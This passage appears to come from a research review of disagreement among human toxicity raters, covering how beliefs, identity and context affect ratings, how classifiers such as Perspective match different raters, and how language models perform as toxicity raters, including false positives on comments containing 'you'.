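Associations were clearer in the second study. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21), and traditionalists rated them as more offensive (0.14). Raters' racist beliefs had a borderline association with offensiveness ratings and none with racism ratings, the reverse of the first study. Many of these posts contained swearing or slurs, so the dialect may not be the only cause of the differences in ratings. Conservatives differed most on posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word, which they rated as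 more racist (0.47).

Later papers often leave out these effect sizes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) repeats the findings on anti-Black language and African American English side by side, as if they were equally strong. It also describes a 2019 experiment in which raters were less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, distinguish disagreement that more information or time would reduce from disagreement that comes from different beliefs. Disagreement about dialect seems to be at least partly the first type, since information changed the ratings. More information would probably do less to settle whether a complaint about government benefits is racist.

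For vulgar posts, traditionalism had the strongest association with offensiveness ratings (0.25), and racist beliefs had no association. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) found a small gap in the same direction when Americans rated YouTube comments on political news. Republicans marked 94% of the comments containing the word "fuck" as offensive, and Democrats marked 88%.

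### Identity and belief as predictors

Sap and colleagues count race, gender and political leaning as identities, and the seven attitudes as beliefs. Some identities and beliefs overlap. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative leaning, but only at −0.19 with being Black rather than white.

The paper reports each association separately, but its figures can be combined to estimate what politics adds once beliefs are known. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related among people who are alike in a third:

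r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In "Annotators with Attitudes", ratings of how racist anti-Black posts were had a correlation of −0.574 with raters' racist beliefs and −0.441 with conservative leaning. Racist beliefs and conservative leaning had a correlation of 0.703 with each other. Calculated from these correlations, the partial correlation between conservative leaning and the ratings is −0.06 after controlling for racist beliefs, while the one between racist beliefs and the ratings is −0.41 after controlling for political leaning. So conservatives seem to have rated these posts as less racist mainly because more of them held racist beliefs. A conservative and a liberal with the same score for racist beliefs would have given similar ratings on average.

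Vulgar posts show the same pattern. Traditionalism has a partial correlation of 0.19 with the ratings after controlling for politics, while politics has one of 0.05 after controlling for traditionalism. These estimates assume linear relationships, and they could understate the role of politics if the study measured it less precisely than beliefs.

Even a real difference between groups is a poor guide to how any one member will rate a post. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, discuss the mistake of using a group's average behaviour to explain what individuals do. For example, given the gap of 0.30 between Black and white raters, and if ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would find the anti-Black posts more offensive than a randomly chosen white rater about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Beliefs are also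 an imperfect guide to individual ratings. Of two random raters, the one with the higher score for racist beliefs would give the lower racism rating about 69% of the time.

Later work mostly supports the finding that beliefs predict ratings better than identity does. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) predicted people's ratings from short descriptions of their values. These descriptions predicted ratings better than demographics did in four of five datasets, including one on toxicity. But a language model had inferred the values from each person's earlier ratings, so the descriptions may capture rating habits more than beliefs.

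In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) measured the beliefs of 43 people in Britain directly and had them label 1,600 posts for sexism or misogyny. People who were hostile to feminism, or who favoured social hierarchies, used these labels less often, much as people with racist beliefs were lenient towards anti-Black posts. People with high scores for authoritarianism used the labels more often, though those with very high scores did not differ significantly from moderates. The rater's gender had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The sample was small, and the raters agreed barely more often than they would have by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.02).

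Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, are more cautious. They reanalysed four other datasets on toxic, offensive or hateful language and found that in two of them, no rater characteristic mattered by itself. Some mattered only in combination with others or for certain kinds of text. One reason may be that averaging over mixed posts can hide the influence of raters' beliefs. Sap and colleagues found that raters with racist beliefs tended to give lower ratings to one kind of post and slightly higher ratings to another.

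In one of the other two datasets, how much people valued protecting others from harm did matter by itself. In the other, so did whether they were fine with seeing a given post and whether they thought it should be removed, though asking those questions is close to asking for the toxicity rating again. Maurer and colleagues adjusted for differences between posts as well as between raters. Sap and colleagues' second study adjusted only for differences between raters, and their first had just five posts of each kind, so their results are less certain to hold for other posts.

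### What it means for a classifier to agree with some raters

If people disagree, a classifier's scores can't match everyone's ratings equally well. In this invented example, two people rate four texts from 1 to 5.

| Text | Classifier's score | Rater X | Rater Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite remark that an ethnic group is lazy | 0.15 | 1 | 4 |
| Friendly post in dialect | 0.35 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheerful post with a swearword | 0.60 | 3 | 2 |
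| Openly racist insult | 0.90 | 5 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation with the classifier is 1 for X and 0.4 for Y. A correlation of 1 means only that the classifier ranks the texts in the same order as X, not that it reflects X's views. But a developer who filters text by this score will first remove the texts X dislikes most and will keep the polite remark, which Y finds worse than the swearing. The remark is therefore a false negative by Y's ratings but not by X's.

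Sap and colleagues tested Perspective for such differences by using it to score their 571 posts in October 2021. They split the raters at the average score for each attitude and calculated the correlation between Perspective's scores and each half's ratings. For racism ratings of anti-Black posts, the correlation was 0.29 among people with more racist beliefs and 0.17 among those with fewer. For racism ratings of posts in African American English, the correlation was 0.22 higher for women than for men and 0.14 higher for language purists than for other people. It was also 0.08 higher for white raters than for Black raters, but this difference was not significant.

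Sap and colleagues infer from the first result that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as people with racist beliefs do. That doesn't follow, because a correlation can't show whether scores are too low. Both correlations are also weak, and there was no significant difference in the offensiveness ratings of the same posts. People with few racist beliefs may have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist, which would lower the correlation by narrowing the range of ratings.

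The difference could also be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.056, but this appears to come from a one-sided test. These posts had at most 678 ratings, and with so few, a two-sided test would give about 0.1 or more. This is also one of 80 comparisons in the paper, 13 of which had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about four, or eight if all the tests were one-sided in whichever direction the difference went. Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot study.

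Later comparisons don't show that Perspective consistently agrees more with one group of raters. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had 484 volunteers from around the world rate 300 examples from a hate speech dataset. Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with white raters, the lowest for any ethnic group, and 0.32 with Black raters. The correlation was 0.34 for both men and women. The examples were not chosen for dialect, so these results don't directly contradict the earlier one.

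Weerasooriya and colleagues compared nine open classifiers, including Detoxify, with Democratic, Republican and independent raters. The classifiers agreed about equally with all three groups on what was offensive, and slightly more with Republicans on what was not.

### From human-written posts to the output of detoxified models

People wrote all the posts in "Annotators with Attitudes", and Sap and colleagues chose the three kinds because earlier work had found that such text is often wrongly flagged as toxic or passed as harmless. Most output from a detoxified model is far less contentious. For example, hardly anyone's beliefs would lead them to object to a description of a Belgian-style ale, but Perspective gave one a toxicity score of 0.90 in DeepMind's 2021 study.

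The finding about profanity is the easiest to apply to other texts, because a swearword can offend a traditionalist whoever wrote it. In *HateBench*, Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts, many of which contained profanity. Traditionalist raters would probably agree with Perspective's flags more often, so the number of false positives depends partly on who rates the texts.

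The finding about dialect probably applies too, but the effect is small unless the text also contains swearing or slurs. DeepMind's raters gave similar average ratings to continuations of tweets in African-American and White-Aligned English, and raters with different beliefs might well have done the same. Replacing people with language models would not remove the dialect bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated text in African American English as more toxic than text in standard American English.

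The evidence on identity terms is less direct. In the second study, Perspective's scores for posts with slurs or similar words matched the offensiveness ratings of people with more racist beliefs better than those of people with less racist beliefs (a difference of 0.15). But many of the flagged outputs in DeepMind's study contained the word "gay", sometimes in harmless sentences such as a travel tip. Sap and colleagues didn't test neutral mentions of a group, so their results don't show whether beliefs affect how people rate such mentions.

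The finding about prejudice without swearwords is the most relevant to low-scoring text, because classifiers often give such text low scores. It suggests that people with different beliefs would disagree about polite stereotypes in a model's output, and that the choice of raters could change how many false negatives a study finds. This is unproven, because none of these studies measured people's beliefs and then had them rate a detoxified model's output.

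The closest comparison for chatbot responses is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, all from a model without safety filtering. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but political leaning and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. So we can't assume that conservatives and liberals will disagree about a chatbot's toxicity just because they disagreed about anti-Black posts in "Annotators with Attitudes". But Ali and colleagues didn't measure racist beliefs or traditionalism, and opposite effects on different responses could have cancelled out.

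Instructions may also reduce the influence of beliefs. Sap and colleagues wanted raters' personal impressions, whereas DeepMind trained its raters and gave them written instructions. But those instructions left open how to rate discriminatory political opinions, so raters had to use their own judgment on the texts where their beliefs probably matter most.

Simulated raters are not yet a good way to test how beliefs affect toxicity ratings. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) gave the attitude questions and posts from "Annotators with Attitudes" to seven language models that were told to play various people. Human raters with more racist beliefs had rated posts targeting Black people as less offensive and posts in African American English as more offensive. Only one model, Gemma 7B, reproduced this pattern.

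## Ratings from the communities a comment is about

In one of the two studies in "Annotators with Attitudes", Black raters found anti-Black posts somewhat more offensive than white raters did, but few of the raters were Black. Two larger projects recruited raters by identity to test whether people judge comments about their own group differently than others do. If they do, a classifier trained on a general pool of raters could give low scores to insults that only the targets recognise, or high scores to text that the supposed targets find harmless.

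### Three pools, one set of comments

Goyal and colleagues took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, of which a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. The raters formed three pools: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. All raters were aged 18 to 35, lived in the United States, and had answered at least 75% of a set of screening questions correctly. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, producing 382,500 sets of ratings.

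Raters scored toxicity from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic). For each comment, Goyal and colleagues subtracted the control pool's average from the identity pool's average, so a negative difference means that the identity pool found the comment more toxic. For example, if the African American raters averaged −0.6 and the control raters 0.6, the difference is −1.2.

The table shows how often the averages differed by at least one point. It also gives the control pool's odds of applying each label divided by the identity pool's odds. A ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

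| Label | Differed by a point or more, African American and control | Differed by a point or more, LGBTQ and control | Control odds relative to African American pool | Control odds relative to LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 12.4% | 12.5% | 0.986 | 0.957 |
| Insult | 8.5% | 8.5% | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Identity attack | 5.7% | 6.2% | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Profanity | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.954 | 0.957 |
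| Threat | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Differences in the rating scales and the rarity of threats may explain why the groups seem to disagree about toxicity but agree about threats and profanity. Toxicity ratings span three points and the others only two, so a one-point gap is a third of the toxicity scale but half of the others. Threats are also presumably rare in news comments, and raters in different pools will agree on any comment where none of them sees one. Measured by odds, however, the control pool differed most consistently from both identity pools on threats.

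The 12% figure also needs a baseline, because two pools of five people will sometimes differ by chance. Suppose half the people in every group would call a comment toxic (−1) and half would call it not toxic (1). Two pools of five would then differ by a point or more 11% of the time. If only 30% of people would call it toxic, this would happen 8% of the time. Chance gaps are smaller for the many comments that are less divisive, but "very toxic" answers widen them. Goyal and colleagues did not compare two control pools with each other, so we can't tell how much of the 12% comes from identity.

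Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) supplied part of the missing baseline in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, where they reanalyzed the same ratings to measure agreement on toxicity within and between pools. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24 in the control pool, 0.27 in the LGBTQ pool and 0.20 in the African American pool. A comparable measure between pools ranged from 0.18 to 0.21. Adjusted for the low agreement within pools, agreement between them was 0.80 to 0.84, where 1 would mean that belonging to different pools made no difference. The pools therefore had somewhat different standards, but two members of the same pool disagreed nearly as much as two members of different pools.

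Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments whose two averages differed by a point or more mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those whose averages were equal. They take this as support for using identity pools on comments that mention an identity. But two thirds of the whole sample mentioned one of the two groups by design, so 71% is barely above the overall rate, while 50% is well below it. Many of the comments with equal averages were probably so bland that all ten raters gave the same answer, and bland comments mention identities less often.

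### Which pool was harsher

Two papers summarize Goyal's study in ways that its results don't support well. Dutta and colleagues say it found that both identity pools considered comments more toxic than the control pool did. Orlikowski and colleagues cite it as evidence that groups such as LGBTQ people tend to find attacks on themselves more toxic.

Across all comments, the LGBTQ pool was slightly more likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic. The odds ratio of 0.957 means that if the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 19.3% toxic. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, but it was less likely to call a comment an insult. The sample mixed comments that attack a group with comments from discussions within the group, and Goyal and colleagues did not analyse the two separately.

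Where the pools differed by a point or more, the control pool was more often the harsher one. The paper reports that the control pool found 7.2% of these comments toxic and the African American pool 4.5%, but these figures make sense only as shares of all comments. The scale stops at 1, so a gap of a point means that at least one pool's average was 0 or lower, and nearly every disputed comment should count as toxic for one pool or the other. On that reading, the control pool found about 58% of the disputed comments toxic and the African American pool 36%. For disputes between the control and LGBTQ pools, the shares are 53% and 42%.

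Individual comments show how both errors could arise. One comment read, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of five control raters called it toxic, but no LGBTQ raters did, and Perspective scored it 0.5. Another comment complained that a news story had left out the race of a black killer and his white victims. All five African American raters called the comment toxic, but no control raters did, and Perspective scored it 0.38.

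These examples are persuasive, but Goyal and colleagues chose them from the comments with the largest gaps, where chance has the most influence. If opinion in every group were evenly split on a tenth of the 25,500 comments, chance alone would produce about five comments that every rater in one pool called toxic and no rater in the other did.

It is also unclear whether labels from a particular pool of raters make a better classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on each pool's labels and tested how often it ranked a toxic text above a harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, the LGBTQ pool's classifier did so 79% of the time, the control pool's 75% and the African American pool's 71%. On Civil Comments, the order was reversed, with 91% for the African American pool's classifier, 90% for the control pool's and 87% for the LGBTQ pool's.

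### Insiders and outsiders in ModelCitizens

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) covered more groups. It started with 2,520 statements from ToxiGen about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. A language model wrote these statements, so they are closer to model output than news comments are. Each statement was rated from 1 to 5 by three members of the group it was about (insiders) and three other people (outsiders). In total, 828 Americans gave about 40,000 ratings. A text counted as toxic if its score was above 3.

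Insiders and outsiders reached opposite verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Chance accounts for some of this. If a quarter of insiders and a quarter of outsiders found each post toxic, the majorities of three random insiders and three random outsiders would still differ on 26% of posts. But chance alone would make outsiders the harsher raters in only about half of the disagreements. The stronger evidence of a real difference is that the disagreements were lopsided, in a direction that depended on the group.

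Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, and higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when outsiders overlook something insiders find toxic, and "amplified harm" when outsiders object to something insiders find harmless. The two were more balanced for content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, but amplified harm was more common overall. The researchers suggest that Americans have become especially alert to offence against some groups.

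The wording of the question may have contributed to the amplified harm in ModelCitizens. Raters judged how toxic a statement was to the group it concerned, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a remark about women may still give it a 4 because they think women would mind. The amplified harm may therefore reflect a mistake about what insiders think rather than a stricter standard. In Goyal and colleagues' study, raters instead used a general definition of toxicity that did not refer to a group.

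The insiders were also a narrow sample. Nine in ten of the Jewish insiders were men, and 93% of the women were Christian. Alphas for the eight groups were between 0.30 and 0.47, so raters disagreed too often for three insiders to reliably represent a whole community.

### What context changed

Suvarna and colleagues then had GPT-4o write two short Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one benign, with a comment before the statement and a reply after it. Insiders checked the conversations for realism, which left 4,302, and raters judged the statements again in context. For example, a claim that all Asians love kung fu films reads differently as a boast about a stereotype than as a quotation from someone asking whether the stereotype is true.

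Context reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders about content concerning Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. Context also changed verdicts, mostly from harmless to toxic for posts about Black people, Muslims and women, and mostly from toxic to harmless for posts about the other groups. These changes offset each other, so the overall share of posts rated toxic was 40% with and without context.

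These results combine hostile and benign conversations, which presumably push ratings in opposite directions. They show that context affects ratings, but not how much raters of a real conversation would disagree.

### How well classifiers matched insiders

Suvarna and colleagues tested classifiers and language models against the insiders' labels on 669 posts. F1 scores are given as percentages.

| System | Accuracy, all posts | F1 | Accuracy, posts with context |
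|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 20.6 | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6% | 32.2 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 69.0 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 69.6 | 65.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 71.2 | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on insiders' labels | 75.2% | 71.8 | 74.5% |

Perspective's accuracy overstates how well it detects toxic posts. About 40% of the posts in the full dataset are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 60% of the time. Perspective's F1 score and accuracy together imply that it correctly flagged about 5% of the test posts as toxic. If 40% of the test posts were toxic, it missed roughly 87% of the toxic ones.

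The cutoff of 0.7 explains part of this, since a lower one would have caught more. Some of the missed posts could have scored 0.6, so they aren't all low-scoring texts. Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that Perspective misses machine-written prejudice that the people it targets recognise. For posts with context, Suvarna and colleagues gave Perspective the statement together with the surrounding comments, so the score reflected those comments too.

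The language models made the opposite mistake. The same calculation suggests that o4-mini caught more than nine in ten of the toxic posts but wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. Like many outsiders, it tended to overestimate harm. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 64.3% before this training, and training on insiders' labels clearly improved it. Training on outsiders' labels raised accuracy to 72.3%, and training on both sets raised it to 74.9%. Of the 669 posts, the model trained on insiders' labels classified about 19 more correctly than the model trained on outsiders' labels, and its total differed by two posts from that of the model trained on both. Either difference could be chance. Most of the improvement seems to come from having human labels for this kind of text, whoever provided them.

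### How much demographics explain

Neither study measures how much of the total disagreement between raters comes from their identities. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated this for ten datasets. Their regression divides the variation in ratings into parts associated with the rater's characteristics and with the text, and a remainder. The table shows the results for four datasets on toxic or offensive language, including POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness.

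| Dataset | Rater characteristics | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Annotators with Attitudes" | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| *NLPositionality* | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| POPQUORN | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |

The first two figures for rater characteristics cover attitudes and demographics, while the last two cover only demographics. By contrast, a similar set of characteristics explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

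These percentages understate how much rater characteristics contribute to disagreement, because the total variation includes differences between texts, which rater characteristics can't explain. Excluding those differences, rater characteristics still explain only 3% (*NLPositionality*) to 14% (*Designing Toxic Content Classification*) of the variation.

Newer figures are similar. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between raters of the same text in any of three datasets. In DICES, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, the maximum was 1.7%. Overall, two raters agreed on 63% to 71% of labels, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

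Another approach is to test whether knowing a rater's demographics helps a program predict that person's ratings. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tried this with 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people. Their program had a separate component for each rater, and they added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned raters to groups at random. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without the gender component, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups. None of the four characteristics improved predictions significantly. This is a demanding test, though, because the program had already learned from each person's own ratings, so demographics could help only by adding information that those ratings didn't provide.

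Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, removed that advantage. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict ratings, using part of a collection of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people that covered offensiveness, chatbot safety and three other qualities. For people whose ratings were in the training data, giving the model their demographics helped, but giving it an identification number for each person helped much more. For new people, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gains came mainly from raters with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education. The model apparently used the combination to recognise individuals, without learning much about the groups.

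Maurer and colleagues suggest why some other studies found stronger effects. They found that no rater characteristic mattered by itself in two datasets, one of which was POPQUORN. An earlier analysis had linked POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings to demographics, but it didn't account for some raters being harsher than others on every text. If a few harsh raters happen to share an identity, their harshness can look like a group difference. Goyal and colleagues' regression may have the same weakness, which would make the small differences it found less certain than they appear.

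### Why small effects can still matter

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), however, examined comments on which raters split into opposing groups. It found a link between this split and the rater's ethnicity, especially for African American raters, in every dataset it tested except that of Sap and colleagues. The paper didn't measure how much of all disagreement this link explains, so its finding doesn't contradict the small percentages.

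The percentages also average over texts, so opposite effects cancel out. In ModelCitizens, outsiders rated texts about Asian people more leniently than insiders did, and texts about Black people more harshly. A regression with a single term for outsiders would show a smaller effect than either. Orlikowski and colleagues used general collections of text in both of their studies, and they wrote in the 2023 paper that group information should help more when the texts concern the groups being compared. Hardly any of this evidence on how much demographics explain comes from such texts.

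A real difference between groups can reverse the majority label even when it explains very little of the variation in ratings. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another find a comment toxic, so the majority label is "not toxic" in the first group and "toxic" in the second. If the groups are equally large, group membership explains only 1% of the variation in their answers, and two members of the same group agree just one percentage point more often than two members of different groups.

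Wang and colleagues make this argument more generally. They treat a rating as the sum of how people in general see the text, a shift due to the rater's demographics, and a personal remainder. Averaging over n raters divides the variance of the personal remainder by n but leaves the demographic shift in place. Demographics can therefore matter for a group's average even when they are useless for predicting one person's rating.

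Their experiments fit this explanation. When language models were given demographic profiles and had to reason about them, their accuracy for individual raters hardly changed (0.587 before, 0.588 after), but their mean squared error in predicting the share of raters who would object to a text fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Some of this gain may come simply from giving the model different inputs for different raters. Without profiles, the input is the same for every rater, so a model will tend to predict that they all answer alike, which gives poor estimates when opinion is split.

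Five raters per pool are far too few to detect such differences on a single comment. In the example with 45% and 55%, a pool of five from the first group would have a toxic majority 41% of the time. A study would need nearly 400 raters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can instead combine ratings of many comments of the same kind, as Goyal and colleagues and Suvarna and colleagues did, but this shows how the groups differ on that kind of comment, not on any particular one.

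### Information or error

The disagreement that demographics don't explain could come from carelessness or from differences in personal standards that no demographic question captures. Hu and Collier mention personality, moral beliefs and experience as possibilities. The small percentages that demographics explain therefore don't show that disagreement is mostly error.

Disagreement among raters could be error on some comments and information on others. Researchers who see it as error try to remove it with better instructions, more raters and majority labels. Those who see it as information prefer to report each group's or each person's ratings, because a majority label hides the views of anyone outside the majority.

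Zhang and colleagues trace disagreement to four sources: differences between raters, difficult comments, unclear instructions and randomness. Their taxonomy also separates disagreement that more information would reduce from disagreement that would remain. These distinctions suggest some ways to tell error from differing standards.

If raters disagree less when given context, clearer instructions or more time, some of their earlier disagreement was error. In ModelCitizens, context reduced disagreement about content concerning Asian and Black people. Disagreement rose for the other groups, which is harder to interpret because a conversation changes what people are judging as well as helping them understand it.

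Dutta and colleagues had ten experienced raters judge 50 comments. Alpha for toxicity was 0.27 among the six with at least five years' experience of subjective tasks and 0.40 among the four with one year, compared with 0.14 among the original Civil Comments raters. For profanity, the experts reached 0.59 and 0.81, and the ordinary raters 0.22 to 0.29. Whether a comment contains a swearword is close to a question of fact, so much of the ordinary raters' disagreement about profanity was probably error. Even the experts disagreed a good deal about toxicity, which suggests that their standards differ. These comparisons are only suggestive because there were few raters and comments, and the mix of comments differed from that of the full datasets.

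Researchers can also show the same comment to the same person twice. Someone with a settled standard should give the same answer both times, and a misclick is unlikely to recur. However, Zhang and colleagues note that people may waver on borderline comments, and that their beliefs can change if the gap between ratings is long enough. Raters can also repeat an answer because they are in a hurry both times, flagging every comment that contains a swearword and missing every insult that doesn't. Others flag swearwords because they find them toxic. To tell these two kinds of rater apart, a study would have to give them enough time and ask for their reasons.

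Some errors make groups look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues warn that people on crowdsourcing platforms sometimes misstate their background to qualify for more work. If a tenth of the raters recruited as members of a group don't belong to it, any real difference between the group and outsiders will look about a tenth smaller.

Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Suvarna and colleagues report having raters judge the same comment twice under the same conditions, so their data can't show how much of the disagreement within each pool is error. The lopsided results in ModelCitizens are the best evidence here of real differences between groups, because random mistakes would not make outsiders too lenient about one group and too harsh about another. In Goyal and colleagues' study, large gaps were almost equally common in both directions, so many of them could be due to chance.

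## Language models as toxicity raters in 2026

Perspective API is about to close, so researchers are turning to general-purpose language models as toxicity raters. These models can recognise prejudice that contains no rude words, but in ModelCitizens, OpenAI's o4-mini also flagged nearly half of the harmless posts. False positives at that rate are a much bigger problem when toxic text is rare, because they make up a larger share of the flagged posts.

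In the largest test under such conditions, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), seven language models and seven classifiers were compared with crowd raters' labels on news comments from Civil Comments. Yue and Vance rebuilt 270,967 reply threads containing 1,251,487 comments, 7.6% of which were toxic by majority label.

### How much the models flagged

Two of the models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They rated comments with the same question as the crowd, which had four answers from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Either of the two most toxic answers counted as a flag. Haiku and the open model Qwen2.5 7B labelled every comment. Four other open models and Sonnet labelled a sample of 60,668 comments.

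Raters who flag different numbers of comments are hard to compare, so Yue and Vance also had both Claude models rate the sample from 0 to 100. They then counted the highest-rated comments as flagged, matching the number the crowd had called toxic. They applied the same limit to the open models and to Detoxify. As a human benchmark, they compared the answer of one randomly chosen rater per comment with the majority answer of that comment's other raters. In the table, the share of correct flags can be calculated from the other figures and the base rate.

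| Rater | Comments flagged | Toxic comments found | Harmless comments flagged | Flags that are correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, four answers | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 22% | 0.25 |
| Sonnet, four answers | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 21% | 0.23 |
| Haiku, 0 to 100 | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 37% | 0.31 |
| Sonnet, 0 to 100 | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 38% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 35.6% | 5.3% | 36% | 0.30 |
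| Detoxify | 7.6% | 54.2% | 3.8% | 54% | 0.50 |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 39% | 0.43 |

When the models chose among the four answers, nearly four in five of Haiku's and Sonnet's flags were false positives by the crowd's standard. Detoxify matched the crowd better than any of the language models. It had an advantage because it was trained on comments labelled according to Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, although this version's training comments came from Wikipedia discussions, not news sites. The majority labels are also noisy, because two thirds of the comments had only four raters.

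Haiku would be almost useless for measuring small reductions in toxicity if it had similar error rates on language model output. Suppose 1% of a model's output was toxic. Haiku would flag 65.1% of the toxic output and 18.8% of the rest, or 19.3% of the total. If a developer halved the toxic share to 0.5%, Haiku would still flag 19.0%.

### False positives on comments that say "you"

Haiku's false positive rate varied widely and rose with the number of second-person words in a comment (such as "you" and "your"), so its errors may not affect every model equally. The table shows how often each rater flagged harmless comments.

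| Rater | No second-person word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Longer comments tend to contain more second-person words, but the effect held among comments of similar length. It also held for the 73% of harmless comments in which no rater had seen toxicity or a more specific fault such as an insult. Among these, Haiku flagged 8.3% of comments with no second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more.

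Detoxify's false positive rate also roughly tripled, but it rose by only 6 percentage points, compared with 39 for Haiku. The percentage-point increase matters more than the ratio when comparing groups of texts.

Yue and Vance show the consequences by testing the common belief that online discussions become more toxic as replies pile up. Replies deep in a thread usually address someone. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of replies according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. The difference between the trends disappears when only comments with the same number of second-person words are compared.

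Perspective's slightly higher scores for ordinary news vocabulary had a similar effect in Hede and colleagues' comparison of news programmes.

### Rewriting "you" as "they"

People often address someone in order to disagree, so comments that say "you" may differ from others in more than the pronoun. To test whether the word itself mattered, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and so on. Haiku then labelled the original and rewritten comments in random order.

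Among clearly harmless replies at least two levels deep, the rewriting cut the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Among harmless comments that opened a thread, the share fell from 22.7% to 19.9%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other harmless replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%.

The replacement rule sometimes produced bad grammar, so Sonnet also paraphrased the comments in two versions. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person, which is close to the result of the replacement rule.

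On the sample of 60,668 comments, rewriting every "you" removed 67% of the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's. But the pronoun explains less of the false positives. Haiku's false positive rate was 39 points higher for harmless comments with four or more second-person words than for those with none. Rewriting lowered the rate for those comments by 12 points, about a third of the difference. The rest must come from other features of comments that address someone.

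Nobody asked people to rate the rewritten comments, so one possible objection is that the rewriting may have made some of them less toxic by Jigsaw's definition, since an insult is more likely to drive someone out of a discussion if it is aimed at them. For example, Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" only in its original form. However, no rater had called that comment toxic. Haiku also flagged a comment that said "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the version with "they", and the objection doesn't apply to that comment.

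### Stricter cutoffs, other prompts and chatbot dialogues

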